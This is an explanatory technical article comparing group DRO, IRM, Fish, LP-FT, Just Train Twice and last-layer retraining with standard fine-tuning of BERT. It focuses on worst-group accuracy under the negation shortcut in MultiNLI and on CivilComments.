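# Out-of-distribution generalisation methods compared with standard fine-tuning in language models: IRM, group DRO, Fish and LP-FT

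## What standard fine-tuning assumes and when it fails

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to make correct predictions on data from a different source than its training data. For language models, it usually becomes a concern after fine-tuning, when developers take a model already trained on a large body of unlabelled text and train it further on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. The fine-tuned model usually does well on new examples of the same kind, but it often does worse on kinds of text that were rare or absent in the fine-tuning data.

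Four methods meant to close that gap appeared between 2019 and 2022: invariant risk minimisation (IRM), group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), Fish, and linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT). Each changes only one part of standard fine-tuning. Most direct comparisons used BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters in its smaller version and 340 million in its larger one, far smaller than the language models of 2026. The problem remains in newer models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists distribution shift among nine critical dimensions for large models, alongside hallucination and security.

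### How fine-tuning works

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set out the recipe that the later experiments took over. They pretrained the network on books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and training it to predict the hidden ones. To turn the pretrained network into a classifier, they put a special marker in front of the input and, when the task concerns two sentences, a separator between them. The network computes a vector for every token, and its final vector for the opening marker, $C$, stands for the input as a whole. In the smaller BERT, $C$ has 768 entries. The only new part is a classification layer, a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per label. Multiplying $C$ by $W$ gives a score for each label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

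$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})_y$$

For a task with three labels, $W$ has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, compared with 110 million pretrained ones, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them together. Devlin and colleagues caution that $C$ is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. This matters for LP-FT, which begins by training $W$ alone and so depends on whatever information the pretrained $C$ contains.

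The training procedure looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)), \qquad \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)) = -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $(x_i, y_i)$ is the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, an input with its correct label. The loss $\ell$ is near zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and "standard fine-tuning" and "ERM" are used interchangeably here.

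Nothing in the formula distinguishes one example from another. Suppose the training set falls into groups, with $n_g$ examples and average loss $L_g$ in group $g$. The same objective then reads $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} L_g$. A group that makes up 1% of the data carries 1% of the weight, so a model can neglect it at little cost. (This matters as long as the model still makes errors in training. Networks large enough to fit every training example raise a further complication, which becomes important for group DRO.)

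### What the i.i.d. assumption hides

Minimising the average loss on past examples is a sensible way to do well on future ones if both are drawn independently from the same probability distribution $P$. Statisticians call this condition i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). When it holds, the average loss on a held-out test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training, is a fair estimate of the loss to expect in use.

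In practice, people make the training and test data follow the same distribution by pooling all the data and splitting it at random. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) argues that data does not come shuffled in nature, and that shuffling it destroys information. Its example is MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar. After the mixing, nobody can tell which regularities held for every writer and which held for only some.

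A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. In a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of those of camels show desert. A classifier can reach a low training error by using the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

The same thing is well documented in natural language inference (NLI), where a model receives a premise and a hypothesis, each a sentence, and must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise ("entailment"), might be true ("neutral") or is definitely not true ("contradiction"). To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large NLI datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men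 on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for any of them.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of the label "contradiction", because negating a premise is an easy way to contradict it. This and other habits of the crowd workers allowed a simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis to pick the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 54% of MultiNLI's in-domain test set, where always guessing the most common label yields about 35%. According to Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*,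 the phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the SNLI training set, always under "contradiction".

A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it meets one of these words can do well on a held-out part of the same dataset. The same kind of worker wrote both parts under the same instructions, so the words go with the same label about as often as they did in training. Average accuracy may therefore not distinguish this model from one that compares the two sentences. Training minimises an estimate of the expected loss under $P$, and the held-out set provides a second estimate of the same quantity. Held-out testing can therefore reveal that a model has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a regularity of $P$ itself.

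Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can learn more from the same test set by measuring accuracy separately on groups defined by that feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MultiNLI into six groups, according to the three labels and whether the hypothesis contained one of the four negation words. Their training set had 206,175 examples, and the smallest group, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521, or 0.74%. If the test set has the same proportions, a model that fails on every example in that group loses only 0.74 points of average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, makes such a failure visible. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the worst group for standard models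 tends to be neutral hypotheses with a negation word, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The check's list of four words omits "not", so the hypothesis about the woman who is not taking money would count as free of negation. When a phrase such as "nobody is" has no counterexample in 1,784 occurrences, a random test split from the same source will also contain few or none, however one groups it. Deleting the suspicious examples would not easily solve the problem, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly under the other two labels and so create a new artefact.

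A small calculation by Arjovsky and colleagues shows how minimising average loss can favour the wrong feature even when the right one is available. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance differs between environments, that is, between the separate conditions under which someone collected the data. Least-squares regression of $Y$ on both variables gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ these are 0.09 and 0.91; with $\sigma^2 = 20$ they are 0.05 and 0.95. Pooling the two environments in equal parts gives 1/16 and 15/16. The fit rests almost entirely on $X_2$,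 a consequence of $Y$, because $X_2$ tracks $Y$ with less noise. If something else fixes $X_2$ in a new environment, say at a million, the predictions are wildly wrong, whereas a predictor that used only $X_1$ would carry on as before.

Negation in crowd-written data resembles $X_2$ because the worker received the label first and wrote "nobody" to fit it. Someone who writes "nobody" in an ordinary letter hasn't been given a label.

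### New domains and changed mixtures

"Out of distribution" on its own says only that the test distribution differs from the training distribution, which is how Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, define it. Their survey then sorts the cases by cause, with variation in the data, such as a change of domain, on one side and shortcut features on the other. For judging a method it helps more to ask whether the training data contained the test cases at all. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, make that precise. They treat all data as a mixture of domains $d$, each with its own distribution $P_d$:

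$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

where the weights $q_d$ give each domain's share.

In a domain shift, the test data come from domains absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no training images. MultiNLI has a "mismatched" test set with examples from outside the training domains, as well as a "matched" one. Koh and colleagues call the task of handling such shifts domain generalisation, and usually score it by average error on the new domains.

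In a subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training and only the proportions change. One text example is CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Its domains correspond to the demographic groups a comment mentions. Some of these are small minorities in the training set, and the model does not get the demographic label at test time. Models under subpopulation shift are usually scored by their error on the worst domain. The six MultiNLI groups are another example of this kind of shift.

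In this second setting, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy for any new mixture of the known groups, provided that the distribution within each group does not change. This holds because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups. The bound does not apply to domains absent from the training data. The line between the settings can blur, for instance when a test domain occurs in training but very rarely. Koh and colleagues class their Amazon dataset, which has 539,502 product reviews and treats each reviewer as a domain, as a hybrid of the two.

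### What the four methods change

Three of the four methods require each training example to be marked with the part of the data it came from. These parts may be environments, such as one domain or one kind of test case, or groups, each defined by a label and a misleading attribute, such as "contradiction, no negation word". The table also refers to the gradient, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the weights slightly the opposite way.

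| Method | What it changes | New rule | Extra labels it needs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning (ERM) | Nothing | Minimise the average loss over all examples | None |
| IRM | Objective | Minimise the environments' losses plus a penalty that grows when a single classifier is not optimal in every environment | Environment labels |
| Group DRO | Objective | Minimise the loss of the worst group | Group labels (environment labels can stand in for them) |
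| Fish | Update rule | Favour updates on which the gradients of different environments agree | Environment labels |
| LP-FT | Order of training | Train the final layer with the rest of the model frozen, then train the whole model | Neither |

None of the methods needs environment or group labels at test time. Getting them for training is harder, and having them doesn't guarantee that a method can work. IRM can discard a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength differs between the training environments while the relation that matters stays fixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this condition as crucial and meets it by deliberately constructing environments in which the shortcut's strength differs. If "nobody" signalled contradiction equally often in two environments, IRM could not detect from them that the word was a shortcut. Group DRO needs someone to have named the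 misleading attribute in advance, or at least needs some group in which the shortcut fails.

Group labels and environment labels are not interchangeable. Every example in a group such as "contradiction, no negation word" has the same correct answer, so the best classifier for that group alone always predicts that answer. Such groups suit group DRO, which compares losses, much better than IRM, which is designed to learn a relation between features and labels that holds across environments.

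LP-FT does not need environment or group labels. It assumes that the pretrained network already contains useful features, which full fine-tuning from a randomly initialised final layer might damage.

### Two baselines

Researchers who claim that a method beats standard fine-tuning need to say which data they used for the fine-tuning, especially when the method's environments come from additional data. This is hardly an issue in the MultiNLI experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, because group DRO and ERM train on the same 206,175 examples and differ only in the objective.

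Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, compared all four methods in such a setting. They used ordinary task data, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and suites of short test cases, each aimed at one behaviour, or functionality. One functionality is that negating a positive sentence should make it negative, and a test case for it could be "The movie was not good". They trained on part of these suites and treated each functionality as an environment.

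This gives two reference points. The IID baseline is a model trained only on the ordinary task data. The matched baseline, labelled "Vanilla", is trained on the same ordinary and suite data as the method under test, in the same order, but with the plain average loss. If IRM does better than the IID baseline, the extra cases may account for the whole gain, since standard fine-tuning on them might have done as well. Only a comparison with the matched baseline isolates the method's own contribution. Comparing against the IID baseline helps a developer decide whether to train on the extra cases at all, since doing so may reduce accuracy on the original task.

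In two of their three setups with suite data, the model first goes through standard fine-tuning on the ordinary data, and the special method is used only in a second step, when the suite cases are introduced. A matched baseline in these setups has the same first step, so any difference between it and the method comes from how each handles the second.

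## Worst-group training (group DRO) on natural language inference

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO by fine-tuning the smaller BERT model on the 206,175 MultiNLI examples described above, once to minimise the average loss and once to minimise the loss of the worst of the six groups. They made their own split of the data because the official test set is available only through an online leaderboard, where they could not measure accuracy for each group. They used half of the pooled examples for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The test share was much larger than usual so that even the rare groups would have enough cases for a reliable estimate.

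The group sizes in the table below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The accuracy of a BERT model after standard fine-tuning comes from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Label | Negation word in hypothesis | Training examples | Test accuracy, standard fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Yes | 11,158 | 94.5% |
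| Entailment | No | 67,376 | 86.1% |
| Neutral | No | 66,630 | 81.8% |
| Entailment | Yes | 1,521 | 80.4% |
| Contradiction | No | 57,498 | 77.0% |
| Neutral | Yes | 1,992 | 67.9% |

Only 7% of the hypotheses contain a negation word, and 76% of those are contradictions. The model does best where using negation as a shortcut gives the right answer. A group's size does not reliably predict its difficulty. The smallest group is only the third hardest, while the second hardest, contradiction without negation, has 57,498 examples, but they lack the cue that helps the model identify other contradictions.

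### From a general worst case to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is an older and more general idea than group DRO. Instead of the expected loss under the training distribution, it minimises the highest expected loss under any distribution in a set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

Here $\sup$ means the worst case over the set $\mathcal{Q}$, which the developer chooses to cover the test distributions that might occur. A common choice is every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, but this can include very implausible ones, and guarding against them lowers the model's accuracy.

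Sagawa and colleagues use a narrower set. They assume that the training data is a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every other mixture of the same groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

For a fixed model, the expected loss under such a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g$, a weighted average that is highest when all the weight sits on the group with the largest loss. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, and the objective simplifies to

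$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \hat{L}_g(\theta), \qquad \hat{L}_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 1.1 on neutral hypotheses with a negation word and 0.4 on every other group. The first group makes up 1% of the training data, so the average loss is only about 0.407. The group DRO objective is 1.1, and it falls only if the loss on the first group falls.

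### The training algorithm

Computing the exact maximum would require a pass through all the data before every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and update it along with the model. In each step, the algorithm picks a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for all groups, and draws an example $(x, y)$ from it. Then it performs three updates:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q \, \ell(\theta; (x,y))\big), \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

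The first update raises the group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss. The second rescales all the group weights so that they sum to one. The third is an ordinary gradient step on the model, multiplied by the group's weight. The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the group weights and the model change.

In a worked example, the six MultiNLI groups start with equal weights of 1/6, or 0.167, and $\eta_q = 0.1$, the value that Idrissi and colleagues used. The algorithm draws a neutral example whose hypothesis contains a negation word, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.10. The loss is $-\ln 0.10 = 2.30$, so the group's weight rises by a factor of $e^{0.23} = 1.26$, to 0.210. The six weights now add up to 1.043, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives this group 0.201 and each of the others 0.160. The gradient step on this example is about 21%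 larger than it would have been under equal weights.

If the next example is a contradiction with "nobody" in it, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05 and the group weights hardly change. If the model kept making the same error on neutral hypotheses with negation while its loss elsewhere stayed near zero, ten draws from that group would give it two thirds of the total weight. Once the model improves on the group, the group's weight grows more slowly, and groups with higher losses overtake it.

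Yonatan Oren and colleagues published an earlier group DRO algorithm for language modelling in 2019. At each iteration it focused on the group with the highest average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that their gradual version approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, but the proof applies only to convex losses, for which any local minimum is also a global minimum. BERT's loss is not convex, so the support for using the algorithm on BERT is empirical. The gradual version's running time differs by less than 5% from that of ordinary training for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data).

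### Why the method needs early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with both objectives for 20 epochs and then again for three:

| Epochs | Objective | Average accuracy, training | Average accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Standard (ERM) | 99.9% | 82.5% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| 20 | Group DRO | 99.3% | 82.0% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
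| 3 | Standard (ERM) | 91.5% | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| 3 | Group DRO | 86.1% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

After 20 epochs, group DRO had gained 0.7 points in the worst group, less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points. Both models fitted nearly every training example. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, a model with almost no loss on any example is close to optimal for both average and worst-group loss. As the loss approaches zero, the factor $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$ goes to one, the group weights stop changing, and the gradients they multiply vanish.

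A model can reach this point without learning to compare the two sentences. Idrissi and colleagues show how in a synthetic example with one misleading feature, one reliable feature and 1,200 noise features. A classifier trained on the average loss learns the misleading feature fastest and uses it to separate the majority examples. It then gets the minority examples right by memorising their noise, which leaves no training error but doesn't help it classify new minority examples.

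After three epochs, BERT had not yet fit all the training data, and the two objectives led to different errors. Standard fine-tuning reached 91.5% average training accuracy but only 78.6% on the worst group. Compared with standard fine-tuning, group DRO lowered average training accuracy by 5.4 points and raised worst-group training accuracy by 4.7. On the test set, it raised worst-group accuracy by 11.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4.

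Sagawa and colleagues conclude that regularisation, meaning anything that keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly, narrows the gap between training and test accuracy in every group, so that good worst-group training accuracy carries over to the test set. This explains less than half of the gain on MultiNLI. Higher worst-group training accuracy accounts for 4.7 of the 11.7 points. The other 7.0 come from a smaller drop between training and test, which was 12.6 points for standard fine-tuning and 5.6 for group DRO, although both models had trained for three epochs. (The worst group in training need not be the worst in testing, so this split is approximate.)

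Early stopping barely changed the worst-group accuracy of standard fine-tuning, which was 66.0% after three epochs and 65.7% after 20. Three epochs is also the length that BERT's developers suggest, and most people fine-tune language models briefly because average accuracy levels off quickly. A developer who switches an ordinary BERT recipe to group DRO would therefore already have the regularisation it needs, unless they train for much longer.

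An L2 penalty, the more direct form of regularisation, didn't help BERT on MultiNLI. It adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large weights. The penalty had a large effect on image models. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, group DRO with a strong penalty reached 84.6% on the worst group, compared with 21.3% for standard training with the same penalty. For BERT on MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 10. All of them gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than training without a penalty, and the paper doesn't explain why.

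### The group-size adjustment

Group DRO minimises the worst training loss, whereas the developer cares about the worst test loss, and small groups tend to have a larger gap between the two. In the Waterbirds model with a strong L2 penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

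$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \left\{ \hat{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The developer tunes the constant $C$. The added term can change which group counts as the worst, even though it does not depend on the model's weights. In standard fine-tuning it would have no effect, because adding a constant to an average does not move its minimum. With the term included, a small group can have the highest total even when its training loss is somewhat lower than a large group's, so training continues to reduce the small group's loss.

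With the adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Sagawa and colleagues did not try the adjustment on MultiNLI because they studied it together with strong L2 penalties, which had not helped BERT. The formula suggests that it would have had less effect there anyway. The smallest Waterbirds group, with 56 images, receives $0.134\,C$, while the smallest MultiNLI group, with 1,521 examples, receives $0.026\,C$ and the largest receives $0.004\,C$.

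### Group balancing

Giving rare groups more weight is simpler than group DRO, but it did not improve worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with standard fine-tuning and with a model that saw every group equally often, which amounts to weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency. Under this weighting, an entailment example with a negation word counts 44 times as much as one without. With all three methods tuned on the validation set, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% for standard fine-tuning, 64.8% for the upweighted model and 77.7% for group DRO.

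Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some fixed set of group weights always yields the same model as DRO, and they give a counterexample for non-convex losses. The counterexample has two data points and a model with one parameter. One value of the parameter gives a worst-case loss of 0.6, but any weighted average of the two losses is lowest at one of two other values, where one of the points has a loss of 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the DRO problem, and inverse frequency is only a guess at them. The accuracies by group suggest that this guess is a bad one for MultiNLI, because contradictions without a negation word are the second hardest group but get one of the lowest weights. Group DRO weights groups by their loss, so it can give more weight to a group that is hard but not rare.

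Idrissi and colleagues compared these approaches more thoroughly. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and trained BERT for up to seven epochs. Of their two group-balancing methods, subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, while reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples so that the groups appear equally often.

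On MultiNLI, subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% and reweighting 69.6%, both only slightly above standard fine-tuning at 67.6%. Group DRO reached 78.0%, close to the original figure of 77.7%. On CivilComments, the toxic-comment dataset, group DRO reached 69.9%, behind reweighting at 72.0% and subsampling at 71.8% but ahead of standard fine-tuning at 61.3%. A significance test found no reliable difference there between the three methods that used group labels, so of the two text datasets, group DRO was clearly ahead only on MultiNLI.

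Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is an exception because its shortcut is mild. Negation words occur in few hypotheses, so the model has to learn other features anyway, and strict balancing does more harm than good. The group sizes support this. Subsampling leaves 9,126 MultiNLI examples (six groups of 1,521), or 4.4% of the training set, compared with about 51,000 of 269,000 comments, or 19%, in the four-group version of CivilComments. Even so, a BERT model trained on the MultiNLI subset matched standard fine-tuning on the worst group.

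Reweighting has a similar but less visible problem. Training of the best reweighted model on MultiNLI stopped after two epochs. If an epoch has as many draws as there are training examples, each group would receive about 68,700 draws over those two epochs. The model would then train on each entailment example with a negation word about 45 times, and would never train on roughly a third of the entailment examples without one.

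Idrissi and colleagues also looked at individual predictions and give one example, which they acknowledge is cherry-picked. In the premise, the narrator examines some coffee cups, remembering who had brought Cynthia her coffee, and in the hypothesis he forgets who prepared it. The pair is a contradiction but contains none of the four negation words. The group DRO model classified it correctly, and its prediction depended heavily on the word "remembering". Both group-balanced models misclassified it.

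Subsampling, however, was faster than group DRO and depended much less on regularisation. Across the two text datasets and two image datasets, it took a median of five minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and strong weight penalties, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 10.3 points for group DRO, 12 for reweighting and 1.5 for subsampling.

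### Just Train Twice

Group DRO and group balancing need a group label for every training example. For negation words a simple word search is enough, but for CivilComments someone has to mark which identities each comment mentions. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this with Just Train Twice (JTT). They first fine-tune a model in the standard way for a small number of epochs and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. Then they train a second model from the start, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

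$$J(\theta) = \lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

A briefly trained model tends to rely on the shortcut, so its errors should include many of the examples where the shortcut fails. This step requires no group labels, but Liu and colleagues still use them on a smaller validation set to choose the length of the first stage, the factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the other settings.

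In the Just Train Twice (JTT) paper, JTT raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 67.9% to 72.6%, about halfway to group DRO's 77.7%. On CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, almost as high as group DRO's 69.9%, though the paper also reports that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well on that dataset. JTT's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 78.6%, the lowest of the five methods tested.

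Their analysis of the error set helps to explain the difference, because a model's errors are a poor indication of which group it does worst on when the shortcut is mild. On MultiNLI, the set contained 67.1% of the worst group, but only 2.2% of the examples in the set came from that group. These figures imply a set of around 60,000 examples, or 30% of the training data, most of them hard for reasons unrelated to negation. On CivilComments, the set contained 96.9% of the worst group and was much smaller, at around 11% of the data.

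Liu and colleagues also tested a version of DRO that doesn't use groups. It minimises the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss, and recomputes that set during training. It reached 68.0% on the worst MultiNLI group, practically the same as standard fine-tuning. That group's share of the highest-loss examples shrank as training progressed. On Waterbirds, JTT got worse when they recomputed its error set every 10 or 20 epochs instead of keeping it fixed.

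JTT's gain on MultiNLI has not held up well. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned and ran it themselves, it reached 67.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 67.6% for standard fine-tuning. It kept an advantage on CivilComments, with 67.8% compared with 61.3%.

### Last-layer retraining

JTT and group DRO both train the whole network to avoid the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary. They argue that standard training already produces features for both the real task and the shortcut, and that the main problem is how the final layer weights them. Much of their evidence comes from images. A network trained on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with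 plain grey.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, has two steps. They fine-tune the model in the standard way, without group labels, then replace the classification layer with a new one trained on a small dataset with groups of equal size. For BERT, they keep the network that computes $C$ and train only a new matrix $W$. LP-FT does these steps in the opposite order. The balanced data comes from the validation set, which is 20% of MultiNLI. The smallest group there should have about 600 examples, so a balanced dataset has only about 3,600 in all. Because this is so small, they add a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero and average the results over ten random balanced subsets.

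The table sets the results beside those of the other methods. Figures in brackets are average accuracies, which Idrissi and colleagues do not report.

| Experiment | Method | Group labels used | MultiNLI, worst group (average) | CivilComments, worst group (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Standard fine-tuning | Validation | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| | Just Train Twice | Validation | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
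| | Group DRO | Training and validation | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Standard fine-tuning | Validation | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| | Just Train Twice | Validation | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| | Group subsampling | Training and validation | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| | Group reweighting | Training and validation | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| | Group DRO | Training and validation | 78.0% | 69.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Standard fine-tuning | None | 65.9% (82.8%) | 55.6% (92.1%) |
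| | Last-layer retraining | Validation | 74.7% (82.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Last-layer retraining recovered about three quarters of group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI and lost 0.7 points of average accuracy, half as much as group DRO. On CivilComments it matched group DRO on the worst group but had a lower average. It has an advantage over the other methods because it trains on the validation data as well as using it for tuning. The CivilComments columns are less comparable across experiments than the MultiNLI ones because some researchers score 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of identity and label, while others merge the identities and score four. Koh and colleagues also ran group DRO on the rest of the WILDS benchmark, where Fish is the more relevant comparison.

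### Re-tests since 2024

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that long training can also cancel out the benefit of class balancing. They fine-tuned BERT without early stopping on CivilComments, where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one. Sampling toxic comments more often, or giving them a higher weight in the loss, improved worst-group accuracy at first, but it then fell to the level of a model trained without balancing. They believe that the model overfits the repeated toxic comments. They also question JTT's assumption that worst-group accuracy rises as standard training continues, which may hold only if the labels are properly balanced.

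Last-layer retraining had seemed to help even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains to better group balance in the held-out set. Retraining on data with the same group proportions as the training set did not improve on standard fine-tuning, while retraining on better-balanced data improved worst-group accuracy considerably. The experiments did not support the paper's initial hypothesis, which was that the network maps the training examples of each class to almost the same point, so that fresh examples give the last layer better information. Two variants that appeared to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. The method therefore saves most of the labelling, but somebody still has to know what the groups are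 or find a good substitute for them.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports the most recent MultiNLI figures. Retraining only the last layer cut BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% with standard fine-tuning to 37.9%, while a variant labelled DFR-FT raised it to 68.6%. JTT reached 62.5%, about the same as standard fine-tuning. With RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, standard fine-tuning reached 71.3% and last-layer retraining 70.9%. The best of the eight methods tested, which did not include group DRO, reached 73.9% on BERT and 77.0% on RoBERTa.

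These experiments used MultiNLI's matched development set, where the hardest group has just 87 examples. Each example accounts for 1.1 points of accuracy, and the sampling error on an accuracy near 62% is about five points. The differences between the better methods are too small to rank them, and three of them tied on RoBERTa because each got an average of 67 examples right. The fall to 37.9%, which is 21 more errors out of 87, is too large to attribute to sampling error. It also conflicts with the 74.7% that Kirichenko and colleagues found for the same kind of model. Hill and colleagues' findings suggest that the quality of the held-out data might account for some of the difference, but the published accuracies alone can't show whether it does.

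Group DRO has performed better when researchers have retested it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that it generally corrected models more strongly than last-layer retraining. The study attributes this to group DRO's ability to change every weight in the model and its use of the whole training set. On one version of the synthetic Squares dataset, however, group DRO corrected about half of the minority examples but lowered accuracy on the majority groups. On CivilComments, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still treats the early-stopped version as the strongest form of group DRO and the one for new methods to beat.

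### Choosing a model without group labels

Every method in the table above except Kirichenko and colleagues' plain baseline used a validation set with group labels to choose its settings and, in most cases, when to stop training. Idrissi and colleagues measured the effect of using group labels this way by choosing models on average validation accuracy instead. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 10.4 for group subsampling, 19.7 for JTT and 15.6 for standard fine-tuning. These losses are larger than most of the differences between methods, and Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

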